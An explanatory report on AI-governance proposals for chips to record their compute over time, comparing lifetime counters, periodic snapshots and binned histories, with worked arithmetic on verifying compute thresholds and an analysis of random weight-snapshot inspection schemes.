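# How Finely Should an AI Chip Record Its Compute over Time? Lifetime Totals, Periodic Snapshots and Binned Histories

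## The three records and the questions they must answer

Data centres use thousands of AI chips, which are processors specialised for the arithmetic of neural networks, to train AI models and then run them for users. Researchers in AI governance have proposed that these chips record the work they do, so that somebody other than the developer can check how large a training run was. The record could take three forms. The chip could keep one running total for its whole life. Its owner or an inspector could also record that total on fixed dates. Or the chip could store how much work it did in each hour, day or week. More detail about time makes some questions easier to answer, but it takes up memory and reveals more about what the chip's users were doing and when.

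Compute is counted in FLOP, or floating-point operations, which are single steps of arithmetic such as an addition or a multiplication. Training compute is the number of these operations used to train one model. It is easy to confuse with a chip's speed, which engineers measure in FLOP per second. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law journal article, compares compute to the distance a car has travelled, which would make a chip's running total the equivalent of an odometer.

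### Why laws count operations

Lawmakers use training compute as a stand-in for what a model can do. Models trained with more compute make fewer prediction errors and tend to do better at practical tasks, though those gains can be sudden and hard to predict. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research service, also gives practical reasons for using the measure. A developer can estimate the figure before training starts. Compute costs money, so a threshold mainly affects developers with large budgets. Third parties such as cloud companies can potentially check the figure without access to trade secrets. Chip records would help them make that check.

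The stand-in is rough. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* cites estimates that better algorithms improve language models every nine months as much as doubling the training compute would. A model below a fixed threshold can therefore match an older one above it. Erben and colleagues point out that capability now also comes from computation after training, when a model reasons at length before it answers. Both works therefore treat a threshold as a filter that selects models for closer examination, not as a measure of danger.

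In the European Union, Article 51(2) of the AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" once its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. The provider must then notify the Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. These rules have applied since 2 August 2025, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025). Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that the Commission's AI Office began to enforce them a year later, with power to demand documents and issue fines.

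American states have chosen a threshold ten times higher. California's law, in force since January 2026, covers models above 10^26 integer or floating-point operations, as defined on the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page. New York's and Illinois's laws take effect at the start of 2027, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*, and both use the same threshold. New York's legislature first wanted to add a cost test of more than $100 million in compute and to include models that learn from a frontier model's outputs. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) describes how an amendment removed both provisions, so the operation count alone determines which models are covered. Only a handful of models are above the threshold so far, and Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier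 AI Systems* gives projections of about 30 by 2027 and over 200 by 2030.

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 also used the 10^26 figure, requiring developers to report any model they trained with more than that many operations. This was the first compute threshold to take effect anywhere. President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025. A later order from his administration set up a voluntary scheme for frontier models but named no figure, leaving that decision to the director of the National Security Agency.

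What counts toward the total matters as much as the threshold. California counts the original training run plus any later fine-tuning (further training on a narrower set of data), reinforcement learning (in which the model improves by trial and reward) or other material modification. New York copied that wording almost exactly, and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes a similar rule in Illinois. The European count also includes generating synthetic data, which is text or other material that one model produces to train another. Under all of these rules, the total can grow for months after the main run ends.

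### Work per model and work per chip

A threshold applies to a model, while a chip can count only its own work. A chip that performs 10^15 operations per second at full speed would need about 3,170 years to reach 10^26 operations alone. Developers get there in months by spreading the work over thousands of chips, so a verifier (the regulator, inspector or treaty partner who reads the records) has to add up the counts from many chips to say anything about one model. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) says that authentic figures from a single chip may be of little use to an auditor, and that researchers still have to work out how large groups of chips could report together.

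Conversely, one chip works on many models. It may train one in spring, serve another all summer, and run a customer's weather forecasts in autumn, and its counter adds all of this together. Serving a model (inference) takes little compute per request, but for a popular product the sum can exceed the training compute by several orders of magnitude. A high total on a chip is therefore poor evidence that anyone trained a large model on it. Subtracting all inference would not be enough to fix this, because generating synthetic data is also inference, and European law counts that compute towards the model trained on the data.

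Two further methods try to connect the number a chip records to the number in the law. Workload classification uses measurements to tell whether a chip is training a model, running one or doing something else. Compute accounting compares all the work that a group of chips did with the jobs that their operator declared and a verifier checked, and any work left over needs an explanation. A record of work over time doesn't replace either method, but it can help with compute accounting. A declared job has a start and an end, so a verifier can compare the work recorded between those dates with the work that the operator claims.

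Performance counters are a standard feature of AI chips. They tally memory accesses, floating-point operations and data sent to other chips. Programmers use them to find faults and speed up their code, and it is convenient that they can control the counters and reset them to zero. But this control makes the counters unsuitable for verification, because an operator (the party that owns or runs the chips) could erase the record of a month of training with one command. O'Gara and colleagues use the term secure meter for a counter that measures similar quantities but that the user cannot alter or reset. They would permit resets only in defined cases, such as the renewal of a licence. The secure meter is still a proposal, and they list as open research questions how to adapt performance counters to the task, prevent unauthorised resets and protect the readings as they leave the chip.

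The records below all depend on a secure meter. If the operator can tamper with the count, dividing it more finely by date doesn't help.

### One week in three records

O'Gara and colleagues mention that a chip might report the number of operations it has ever performed or the number it performed over some period. There is no settled vocabulary for this choice, so the following are working definitions.

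A lifetime counter is a number on the chip that only rises and gives the total work done since the chip entered service. Keeping the count through a power loss takes special hardware. A counter snapshot is a dated reading of the lifetime counter, taken at intervals and stored on or off the chip. A binned history is a list of the work done in each successive interval. The bin width is the length of an interval, or the time between two successive snapshots.

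Our example is a single chip over seven days, with work measured in units of 10^19 FLOP. The chip has done 400 units before the week begins.

| Day | Work done that day | Lifetime counter at midnight |
|---|---|---|
| Sunday before | | 400 |
| Monday | 5 | 405 |
| Tuesday | 5 | 410 |
| Wednesday | 0 | 410 |
| Thursday | 2 | 412 |
| Friday | 5 | 417 |
| Saturday | 5 | 422 |
| Sunday | 1 | 423 |

The middle column is a binned history with one-day bins, and the right-hand column is a set of daily counter snapshots. A verifier who has only the lifetime counter, and first reads it at the end of the week, sees 423 but can't tell whether the chip did that work during the week or over several months.

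The two columns contain the same information, apart from the starting value. Subtracting each reading from the next converts snapshots to bins, so Friday's work is 417 − 412 = 5. In general, if C(i) is the reading at the end of day i and w(i) is the work done that day, then w(i) = C(i) − C(i−1). Starting from one known reading and adding the bins in order recovers the snapshots. Seven bins thus correspond to eight snapshots. The conversion is exact only if the readings fall on bin boundaries. Snapshots taken at noon give the work from noon to noon, which can't be converted into a midnight-to-midnight history. The conversion also fails if a permitted reset falls between two readings, unless somebody noted the count just before the reset.

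Snapshots and bins therefore show the same things when the record is complete, but they differ when part of it is missing. If Thursday's snapshot is lost, the verifier still has 410 from Wednesday and 417 from Friday, and knows that the chip did 7 units over the two days together. The verifier can no longer tell how that work was split between the days, but the week's total is still 23. If Thursday's bin is lost instead, its 2 units are missing from the total, and the remaining bins add up to 21. An operator who wanted to hide a day's work would gain more from a lost bin than from a lost snapshot.

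False entries follow the same pattern. If the operator changes Thursday's snapshot from 412 to 415, the verifier will compute 5 units for Thursday and 2 for Friday, which shifts work between the days but leaves the total unchanged. The false reading must also lie between 410 and 417, because the counter never goes down. A false bin, however, changes the total. A simple remedy is to keep the chip's lifetime counter alongside the binned history, so that the verifier can check the bins against it. If Thursday's bin is missing, the verifier can subtract the 21 units in the surviving bins from the counter's increase of 23 (423 − 400) and find that Thursday's bin held 2. If several bins are missing, the subtraction gives only their sum.

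A weight snapshot is a copy of the model weights (the numbers that training adjusts) in a chip's memory at one moment, or a hash (a short digital fingerprint) of that copy. It can help identify the model on the chip, but it contains no count of operations. It therefore differs from a counter snapshot, which records that count but does not identify the model. Some proposals would catch undeclared training by taking weight snapshots at random times.

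A level histogram is a tally of how long a chip spent at each level of activity, without dates. For the week above, it would show four days at 5 units, one day at 2, one at 1 and one at 0. These counts give the total of 23 but not the order of the days, and 210 different orders would produce the same tally. A level histogram's bins are levels of activity rather than stretches of time, so it cannot place work in a particular week, whereas a binned history can.

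### An example fleet and four tests

One chip and seven days are too small for questions about thresholds. For those, consider a fleet of 25,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP per second. Together they could do 2.5×10^19 operations per second, or 2.16×10^24 in a day of 86,400 seconds. Chips in practice fall short of their peak, because they wait for data, for each other or for repairs. Utilization is the work a chip did as a share of the most it could have done in the same time, and here it is 60%. The fleet then does about 1.3×10^24 FLOP a day, and a training run of 90 days comes to

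25,000 × 10^15 × 86,400 × 0.6 × 90 ≈ 1.17×10^26 FLOP.

The fleet is hypothetical and its numbers are round. Its size is plausible, since O'Gara and colleagues wrote in 2025 that frontier developers typically train on large numbers of advanced chips, and gave more than 100,000 as an example. The run passes the European threshold on its eighth day and the American states' threshold of 10^26 on its 78th. It ends only about 17% above the states' threshold, so a verifier who wrongly left out 13 full days of work would conclude that the run stayed below it.

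The first test of a record is whether it can assign compute to a training window, the calendar period in which a run is said or suspected to have taken place. The verifier wants to know how much of the fleet's compute fell between two dates and how large the error in that figure could be.

A developer might also split a training run, either by training for a month, stopping and resuming in the summer, or by spreading the parts over different chips, accounts or cloud providers. California's definition adds later training to the original run, so a pause doesn't change the compute total under that law. A record passes the split-run test if it helps a verifier notice the parts and connect them. Noticing them mostly requires dates, but connecting them may require evidence about which model was on the chips.

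A lifetime counter stores one number per chip however long the chip runs, while snapshots and binned histories keep adding entries, and narrower bins add them faster. How much this growth matters depends on where the entries are stored, because protected memory on a chip is scarcer than disk space in a data centre.

Exposure is harder to quantify. If a customer rents the chip, a fine enough history shows when the customer's jobs started and stopped, and a competitor might learn from it that a large run was under way. O'Gara and colleagues argue that monitoring hardware should disclose only narrowly specified data. They also warn that leaks, or even the fear of them, could push developers to race harder. They cite the Clipper chip of the 1990s, which the US National Security Agency designed with a back door for government access to phone calls. It never came into wide use, partly because of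 privacy objections. An operation count reveals far less than a phone call, but how much it reveals depends on the bin width and on whether the verifier receives the whole list or only the sum for the weeks in question.

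## Arithmetic: how much compute each record can place in a training window

Suppose a verifier suspects that the example fleet of 25,000 chips trained a large model between two dates. The verifier needs to estimate W, the work the fleet did between those dates. Even a poor record puts bounds on W, because no chip can run faster than its peak speed. The bounds below are this report's own calculations, not published results, and they assume that every chip has a secure meter that the verifier can read.

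*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) calculates the same quantity from outside the chip. It multiplies the chips' power draw by the operations they perform per unit of energy, and integrates the product between two dates. The second factor is hard to estimate because it varies with the type of work, the cooling and even the wear on the hardware. With a meter on the chip, the number of operations is the difference between the readings on the two dates, provided that someone took them.

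### One reading of the lifetime counter

Let P be the most work the fleet can do in a day, C its lifetime total when the verifier reads the counters, S the number of days since the chips entered service, and L the length of the training window in days. The fleet did W inside the window and C − W outside it. Each part has to fit into the time available for it:

0 ≤ W ≤ P·L and 0 ≤ C − W ≤ P(S − L).

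The second condition means that W is at most C and at least C − P(S − L). Putting the two together gives

max(0, C − P(S − L)) ≤ W ≤ min(C, P·L).

For the example fleet, P is 2.16×10^24 FLOP. After 730 days at an average utilization of 50%, the lifetime total is 0.5 × 730 × P, or about 7.88×10^26. A 90-day window could hold at most 1.94×10^26. The other 640 days could have held 1.38×10^27, which is more than the lifetime total, so the lower bound for the window is zero. The verifier learns only that the fleet did between zero and 1.94×10^26 FLOP in those 90 days, and can't tell whether a run passed 10^26. Even the upper bound doesn't require the counter, since anyone who knew the number of chips and their peak speed could calculate it.

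The reading is informative only if the fleet's average utilization over the two years was very high or very low. The lower bound rises above zero if the average was more than 88% (1 − L/S), and it reaches 10^26 at 94%. The upper bound drops below 10^26 if the average was under 6.3%. Erben and colleagues give 20% to 60% as the usual range for training language models, so an ordinary two-year-old fleet falls well between these extremes.

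The range is much narrower for a young fleet. If the chips entered service 120 days ago and ran at 60%, their total is 1.56×10^26. At most 6.5×10^25 of that can have come from the 30 days outside the window, so at least 9.1×10^25 came from inside it. The range still includes the threshold.

### Only the end bins are uncertain

With a binned history of bin width D, the verifier can count all the compute in bins that lie wholly inside the window and none of the compute in bins wholly outside it. The verifier is uncertain only about the two bins that contain the window's start and end.

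The single chip from the earlier example did 23 units of work in a week (a unit is 10^19 FLOP). At its peak of 10^15 FLOP per second, it could do at most 8.64 units a day. Suppose the chip keeps weekly bins and the window opens at the start of Thursday. The chip could have done up to 25.9 units in the three days before Thursday and up to 34.6 in the four days from Thursday on. Either period could therefore contain all 23 units, so the weekly bin shows only that the chip did between 0 and 23 units in the window. Daily bins give the true figure of 13 exactly, because the window opens on a bin boundary.

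In general, let the fleet do w units of work in an end bin, of which a days lie inside the window and D − a days outside. Call the work inside x and the work outside y, so that x + y = w. Since x lies between 0 and P·a, the range of possible values for x is no wider than P·a. But y lies between 0 and P(D − a), and every unit added to x comes off y, so the range for x is also no wider than P(D − a). The smaller of these two limits applies. It is largest when the window's edge cuts the bin in half, which gives

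uncertainty in one end bin ≤ P·D/2.

With two end bins, the gap between the highest and lowest possible values of W is at most P·D. The same limit holds for counter snapshots taken D days apart. The limit does not depend on the length of the window, so a verifier can bound W as tightly for a year-long window as for a month-long one.

The table applies the limit to the 90-day run of 1.17×10^26 FLOP, assuming the fleet did nothing else during those days. The third column subtracts the uncertainty from the true total to give the minimum compute the record is guaranteed to prove.

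| Bin width D | Greatest uncertainty P·D (FLOP) | Least the record proves (FLOP) | Always proves more than 10^26? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 6.5×10^25 | 5.2×10^25 | No |
| 7 days | 1.5×10^25 | 1.02×10^26 | Yes |
| 1 day | 2.2×10^24 | 1.14×10^26 | Yes |
| 1 hour | 9×10^22 | 1.17×10^26 | Yes |

Weekly bins therefore prove that this run passed the American threshold, wherever the week boundaries fall, but monthly bins may not. Suppose the run begins halfway through a 30-day bin and proceeds at a steady pace, and the fleet is idle before and after it. The two full bins in the middle prove 7.8×10^25 FLOP. Each end bin adds 1.9×10^25, but the fleet could have done all of that work in the half of the bin outside the window. The record is consistent with any total from 7.8×10^25 to 1.17×10^26. If the run had begun on the first day of a bin, monthly bins would have given the exact total.

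Records for individual chips can place compute in time more precisely than a fleet total can. Suppose half the chips ran at full speed throughout an end bin and the other half stood idle. Each chip's own record would show that it worked for the whole bin or not at all, while the fleet total would show only 50% utilization, the level that leaves the timing most uncertain. Erben and colleagues suggest that regulators accept averages instead of logs for every chip, because in a cluster of 100,000 chips one fails about every half hour. Averages would reduce paperwork but lose some of this precision.

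### How narrow the bins must be

For a run with total W and a threshold T, the record always settles the question if P·D is smaller than the distance between them:

D < |W − T| / P.

The example run exceeds the 10^26 FLOP threshold by 1.66×10^25 FLOP, which the fleet could do in 7.7 days at full speed, so bins of up to 7.7 days are narrow enough to prove that the run crossed it. If the developer had stopped after 77 days, the run would have ended just below the threshold, and only bins of about two hours could guarantee proof that it stayed below.

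The greatest safe bin width depends on the length of the run, because a shorter run needs a faster fleet to do the same work. To finish in 45 days, the developer would need twice as many chips. A bin of a given width could then hold twice as much work, so the greatest safe width would fall to 3.9 days. With a third of the chips running for 270 days, it would rise to 23 days. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, finds that training times for leading language models have grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020. It estimates that runs longer than about nine months are not worthwhile, because a developer would gain more by waiting for better chips and algorithms. If runs lengthen towards that limit, somewhat wider bins will be enough.

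According to Epoch AI, Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B for 89 days with 3.8×10^25 FLOP. Erben and colleagues put the cluster at 16,384 Nvidia H100 chips, each with a peak close to 10^15 FLOP per second. Bins of up to 19 days would have proved that this run passed the European threshold of 10^25, and even monthly bins would have proved that it stayed under 10^26. GPT-4 took 95 days and 2.1×10^25 FLOP, reportedly on about 25,000 of the older A100 chips. At 3×10^14 FLOP per second per chip, bins of up to 16 days would have proved that it passed the European threshold. Grok 3 took 90 days and 3.5×10^26 FLOP. The longest bins that could prove it passed 10^26 are between 12 and 38 days, if utilization was in the usual range of 20% to 60%. Weekly records would have been enough for all three runs, because their totals were far from the thresholds.

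These widths depend on the peak speed assumed. An H100's figure of 10^15 applies to 16-bit numbers, and Erben and colleagues note that 8-bit numbers typically double the speed. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) tell developers to count all operations equally, whatever their precision. A cautious verifier would then have to assume that the chips might have used the faster format in the end bins. If that format doubles P for the example fleet, weekly bins prove only 8.6×10^25, and the widest safe bin is again 3.9 days. A meter that recorded the number format would remove this problem.

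The verifier could also assume a realistic limit on utilization instead of the theoretical peak. Baker and colleagues mention utilization of up to about 90% for some workloads, but using that limit would narrow the range by only a tenth. A lower limit would narrow it further, but an operator who found a way to exceed it would benefit.

If a developer adds chips during a run, the maximum uncertainty depends only on the fleet's size at the start and end of the run. It is (P₁ + P₂)·D/2, where P₁ is the daily peak in the first bin and P₂ is the daily peak in the last. A fleet that doubles in size during the run therefore has 1.5 times the maximum uncertainty of one that stays at its original size.

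Extra precision is useful only up to a point. The European Commission accepts any estimate of training compute that the developer judges accurate to within 30%. For a run the size of the example, that permits an error of 3.5×10^25 FLOP in either direction, more than twice the whole uncertainty that weekly bins leave. A record more accurate than a developer's forecast could still be useful, but hourly bins would be more precise than European law requires.

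### From the fleet's total to one run

The arithmetic so far assumes that the fleet ran only one job. In practice, W includes everything the chips did in the window, so without a list of declared jobs it is only an upper bound on any single run. That bound can still rule out a large run. If the whole fleet did less than 10^26 FLOP between two dates, no run confined to that fleet and those dates can have reached 10^26 FLOP. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) applies compute accounting to chip-hours in the same way, to show that too few unexplained hours remain for a forbidden run.

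A high total is harder to interpret. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) gives the example of a developer who claims that 80% of a data centre's compute goes to serving users and 20% to training, when in fact the entire site is training one model. If the example fleet's operator made that claim, it would declare 2.3×10^25 FLOP of training instead of 1.17×10^26. Both figures are consistent with the record, and narrower bins wouldn't show which is true.

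No bin width can separate two jobs that share a chip within a bin. If a chip did 5 units in an hour for two customers, either customer could have used anywhere from 0 to 5 of them. One-second bins might show that the jobs took turns, but not which job ran when. Ordinary GPU measurements have the same weakness. Erben and colleagues point out that they don't separate the utilization of processes running at the same time. The operator could keep the jobs on different chips, with some added communication overhead between them.

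The counter may also include operations that the law excludes. To save memory, developers often discard intermediate results during training and compute them again later. Engineers include the repeated operations in hardware FLOP but not in model FLOP. The European Commission excludes these repetitions from training compute, along with evaluations and failed experiments, but a chip counts them all.

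The difference can be larger than the uncertainty the bins leave. For each training example, a language model's forward pass takes about two operations per parameter and its backward pass about four. Repeating the whole forward pass adds two more, so a quarter of the counted operations would be repeats. The example run would then contain only 8.7×10^25 model FLOP. That is still far above the European threshold, but it would fall below the American one if American regulators adopted the same exclusion.

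An alternative is to count compute by model instead of by date. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes a secure processor beside each AI chip that attaches a "receipt" to every intermediate result, recording how much computation went into it. A verifier could then trace the receipts back to the model's random starting weights and add them up to get the run's total, without needing a window. The design has to prevent double counting and stop developers from disguising results from an earlier computation as outside data. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) adds that such a processor is easier to protect physically but creates a single point of failure.

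The window may be wrong. A declared start date 13 days too late is enough to hide that the example run passed 10^26, and narrower bins don't correct that error. A binned history does at least show the verifier that the chips were just as busy before the declared start. The European rule on synthetic data, which covers samples the developer discards but exempts public data, can also lengthen the window, because the developer may generate the data well before the main run. A single longer window would cover both the data generation and the main run without adding uncertainty. If the verifier instead sums separate periods, each has two ends and adds as much as P·D of its own uncertainty.

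Faulty clocks have a similar effect. Clocks that are an hour off can shift up to an hour's work, or 9×10^22 FLOP for the fleet, across each end of the window. This error is trivial compared with the uncertainty from weekly bins, but as large as the total uncertainty from hourly bins. Even with weekly bins, however, the compute proven in the worst case exceeds the threshold by only 1.5×10^24 FLOP, and clock errors of about eight and a half hours at both ends could erase that margin. Narrow bins are therefore worth their storage only if the chips have trustworthy clocks.

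### When a single total is enough

Subtracting the lifetime counter readings at the start of the window from those at the end gives W exactly, without bins. This works well for a declared run, because the verifier knows the dates in advance and can arrange the readings. An inspector who arrives a day late adds an error of at most 2.16×10^24 FLOP. The operator gains nothing by slowing the chips before an inspection, since the counter has already recorded the earlier work. Baker and colleagues have to guard against such slowdowns when they consider measuring a chip's power draw at intervals, so they suggest measuring at random times, or so often that slowing down each time would be impractical.

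Licence renewals could provide the readings. If the meter were reset at each renewal, as O'Gara and colleagues would permit, its total would always cover the time since the last renewal. If the licence period coincided with a training run, that one number would be enough to measure the compute used during the run. This doesn't help when the verifier begins to suspect a run only months later, because the missing reading can no longer be taken.

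A lifetime total also suffices when it is below the threshold. If all the chips together have done less than 10^26 FLOP since they entered service, they cannot have trained a model with more, regardless of when they did the work. The example fleet passes 10^26 FLOP after about 93 days at 50% utilization. By contrast, about 630 chips with the same peak speed would need five years at full speed to reach it, so an operator with fewer could rely on lifetime totals for as long as most chips remain in use. For the European threshold, the corresponding number is only 63 chips.

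The verifier must add up the totals of every chip that could have taken part, including any that have since failed or left the fleet. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) discusses chips that would stop working after a fixed number of operations, and concedes that a developer could evade such caps by splitting a large run into smaller ones. In the example run, each chip does only 4.7×10^21 FLOP, and with twice as many chips, each would do half as much.

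Two operators could also each stay below 10^26 FLOP while working on the same model. Baker and colleagues raise the related problem that small violations in separately checked categories can add up to a large one, and they suggest lowering the threshold for each category, for example by half. If each fleet's threshold were halved to 5×10^25 FLOP, two fleets below it could not together have passed 10^26, but three could.

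## The chance of catching a run with random weight snapshots

A counter can show that a fleet did enough work to train a large model, but not that it trained one. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023), named after a language model that DeepMind trained in 2022, proposed that chips log snapshots of the model's weights. The paper contains the earliest worked-out analysis of how often a chip has to record something for a verifier to catch a forbidden training run. Because the chip records we
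ights rather than operation counts, the result is a probability of detection instead of the margin of error calculated for counters.

### From a snapshot to a run

The weights of a large model don't fit in one chip's memory, so developers divide them into pieces, called shards, and put one on each chip. Every training step updates the shards. In Shavit's scheme, the chip's firmware (the built-in software that controls the hardware) briefly freezes the chip at random moments and copies its shard to the operator's storage. The firmware also computes a hash of the shard and either stores the hash on the chip or sends it to a server the verifier trusts. The hash doesn't reveal the weights, but the operator can't later pass off different weights as the ones that produced it.

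Inspectors then examine a random sample of chips, on site or at a neutral location. They check each chip's serial number, read its hashes and look for signs of tampering. For each hash, the operator must supply a training transcript, which lists the training data in order, the settings and a series of intermediate weights. The verifier repeats short segments of the training on computers that both sides trust and checks that they lead to the logged shard. An authentic transcript shows how much compute the model had used when the snapshot was taken, so a snapshot from one chip can expose a run that used thousands of chips.

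Shavit assumes that a developer will break the rule only if it can still appear compliant. A high chance of detection should deter such a developer, so the inspectors need only a sample.

### Why the moments must be random

An operator who knew the chip would log its weights at midnight could load a harmless model just before and restore the real one just after. Swapping models doesn't work against a counter that only goes up, because the counter would already have recorded the computation. A verifier can therefore announce the dates of counter readings in advance, but must keep the times of weight snapshots unpredictable.

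The firmware gives every clock cycle the same tiny chance of triggering a snapshot. The number of snapshots in a given period then follows a Poisson distribution, which describes independent events that occur at a constant average rate. If a chip takes f snapshots a day on average, the probability that it takes none in t days is e^(−f·t). At an average of one snapshot every ten days, about 5% of chips would take no snapshots in a 30-day period.

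### Equation 1

Shavit asks how many chips the verifier must inspect to find at least one snapshot from a large run. The table's last column gives the values for Chinchilla-1T, a projected trillion-parameter model whose training compute is close to the example run's 1.17×10^26 FLOP.

| Symbol | Meaning | Chinchilla-1T |
|---|---|---|
| H | Compute above which a run counts as large | 1.27×10^26 FLOP |
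| a | Operations one chip can do in a day | 8.64×10^19 FLOP |
| C | Chips the operator owns | 100,000 |
| T | Length of the run | 365 days |
| T_m | Monitoring period, or time between rounds of inspection | 30 days |
| f | Average weight snapshots per chip per day | 0.1 |
| p | Probability of detection the verifier wants | 0.9 |
| s | Chips to inspect in each monitoring period | to be found |

The derivation assumes that the developer uses as few chips as possible. The run takes H/a chip-days, so finishing it in T days takes H/(aT) chips, which is a share H/(aTC) of all the operator's chips. A chip that worked on the run for a whole monitoring period has at least one snapshot with probability 1 − e^(−f·T_m). The probability that a randomly chosen chip both took part and logged a snapshot is therefore

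x = (H/(aTC)) · (1 − e^(−f·T_m)).

If the verifier inspects s chips, all of them fail to reveal the run with probability (1 − x)^s. There are T/T_m rounds of inspection during the run, so the verifier misses it altogether with probability (1 − x)^(s·T/T_m). Requiring this to be at most 1 − p and taking logarithms gives Equation 1:

s ≥ [log(1 − p) / log(1 − (H/(aTC)) · (1 − e^(−f·T_m)))] · (T_m/T).

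Shavit's appendix ends with the inequality sign reversed, as if s were a maximum, but the main text has it right. The formula is slightly conservative because it ignores the extra snapshots that chips accumulate when a run lasts for several monitoring periods.

Chinchilla-1T would take 1.47 million chip-days, or about 4,030 chips working for a year, which is 4.03% of the operator's 100,000 chips. Multiplying by 0.95, the probability that a chip has logged a snapshot within 30 days, gives x = 3.83%. For a 90% chance of catching the run, the verifier needs log(0.1)/log(0.9617) ≈ 59 inspections over the year, which Shavit rounds up to 60, or five chips a month.

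Smaller runs are much harder to catch. GPT-3 used 3.14×10^23 FLOP, which ten such chips could do in a year, and the verifier would have to inspect 24,300 of the 100,000 chips to find one of them. The number of inspections also grows in proportion to the number of chips. For a worldwide stock of ten million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, Shavit calculates that catching a run of about 10^25 FLOP would take 232,000 inspections a year. If one inspector can examine 1,000 chips a year, the work would take 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites an estimate of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide, which would require about 470 inspectors at the chip speed Shavit assumed.

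### Runs just above the threshold

Equation 1 guarantees detection only for runs of at least 2H. A snapshot from the first H operations doesn't prove a violation, because the developer could have stopped there. If the run goes only slightly over the threshold, very few snapshots will come from the part that breaks the rule. In a run of 2H, every snapshot from the second half is incriminating, and the H in the equation refers to the H operations in that half.

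Shavit addresses this by putting half the real threshold into the equation. For a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, the verifier would set H at 5×10^25 and inspect about twice as many chips. The verifier might find a snapshot of a model that had used only 7×10^25 FLOP when the snapshot was taken, and would still have to find out whether training continued.

The 2H condition is a worst-case guarantee, and some smaller violations would be easy to catch. The 90-day example run exceeded 10^26 FLOP only in its last 13 days. At f = 0.1, a chip has a 72% chance of logging a snapshot in that time. All 25,000 chips took part, so inspecting two of them would give a 92% chance of detecting the violation.

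### How often to take a snapshot

The equation gives results for other snapshot rates, with everything else in the Chinchilla-1T example kept the same. Shavit's paper doesn't include these results.

| Average snapshot rate | Chips with a snapshot after 30 days | Inspections per year |
|---|---|---|
| One in 100 days (f = 0.01) | 26% | 219 |
| One in 30 days (f = 0.033) | 63% | 89 |
| One in 10 days (f = 0.1) | 95% | 59 |
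| One a day (f = 1) | Almost 100% | 56 |

Going from one snapshot in 100 days to one in ten days saves 160 inspections a year, but going to one a day saves only three more. At one snapshot in ten days, nearly every chip in the run already holds evidence. The remaining difficulty is that only 4% of the operator's chips took part in the run, which more frequent recording can't change.

The useful snapshot rate depends on how soon the verifier wants to catch the run. If inspectors came every week instead of every 30 days, f = 0.1 would require about 112 inspections a year by the same formula. Chips would have to take a snapshot every 2.3 days to bring that number back to 59. This is about three snapshots per monitoring period, the same as in the 30-day case.

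One weight snapshot every ten days is enough to catch a run, but a binned history would need bins narrower than ten days to guarantee proof that the example run passed 10^26 FLOP.

### Longer runs and more chips

A developer might try to escape by using fewer chips for longer. Each inspection would then be less likely to hit one of them, but the run would also last through more rounds of inspection. Shavit writes the probability of detection for a run k times longer as

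p_d(k) = 1 − (1 − b/k)^(k·s),

where b is the share of chips used in the original run and s is the number of inspections over its original length. This version assumes that every chip in the run has a snapshot. For runs up to 100 times longer, and for values of b up to 20%, the probability falls by less than 5% of its original value. In the Chinchilla-1T example it would fall from 90% to 89.5%, however long the developer waited, provided that inspections continued at the same rate.

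The opposite tactic is to use more chips for a shorter time, in the hope that many will log nothing. Shavit proves that this never lowers the probability of detection. The total chip-time stays the same, so the expected number of snapshots does too, but they are spread over more chips. Suppose the developer uses twice as many chips for 15 days instead of 30. Each chip's chance of having a snapshot falls from 95% to 78%, but with twice as many chips involved, a single inspection is 64% more likely to expose the run. The printed proof omits a logarithm from a derivative, but the result still holds because (1 − e^(−f·t))/t always decreases as t grows.

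The proof also covers a run that uses one group of chips for the first half and another for the second. If the groups belong to different companies, the verifier has to sample all the companies' chips as a single pool, because an audit of one company would find only its small share of the run. Finding snapshots from both halves doesn't show that they belong to the same run. Shavit would require every run to start from verifiably random weights, so that a developer couldn't present one long run as several short ones.

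### Where the assumptions could fail

The equation assumes that developers can divide training perfectly among chips and use every chip at full speed. This favours the developer, since real runs need more chips and are easier to find. At 40% utilization, Chinchilla-1T would need about 10,070 chips, and the verifier would need only 23 inspections a year. However, Shavit uses the H100's 16-bit speed, and a developer who trained with 8-bit numbers might need only half as many chips. The verifier would then need about 119 inspections a year.

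The verifier must also be able to sample every chip that could have taken part in a training run. Shavit would exempt some chips from logging, partly to spare education and small-scale research the burden, and partly because AI chips also run other work, such as climate models, which firmware can't reliably distinguish from training. But if 5% of the 100,000 chips were exempt, those 5,000 could train Chinchilla-1T in a year without logging a single snapshot. Shavit accepts that the guarantee covers only the chips the operator allows the verifier to monitor.

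Unregistered chips create the same gap. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, hundreds of thousands to millions of frontier AI chips have no known owner. They also say satellites might miss sites that use less than 10 megawatts, enough to power roughly 10,000 H100s. A year-long Chinchilla-1T run could fit in such a site, and logging registered chips more often would not reveal it.

The hashes must survive on the chip until an inspector arrives, and the operator must not be able to switch off the logging. Chipmakers would therefore have to sign only firmware that takes snapshots, and prevent operators from going back to older versions. Baker and colleagues doubt that current chips are secure enough for this, because leading AI chips have no region reserved for security functions and manufacturers usually can't repair a hardware flaw after production. They also suggest storing a lifetime count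 of the records each chip has made, so that a deleted record would leave a discrepancy.

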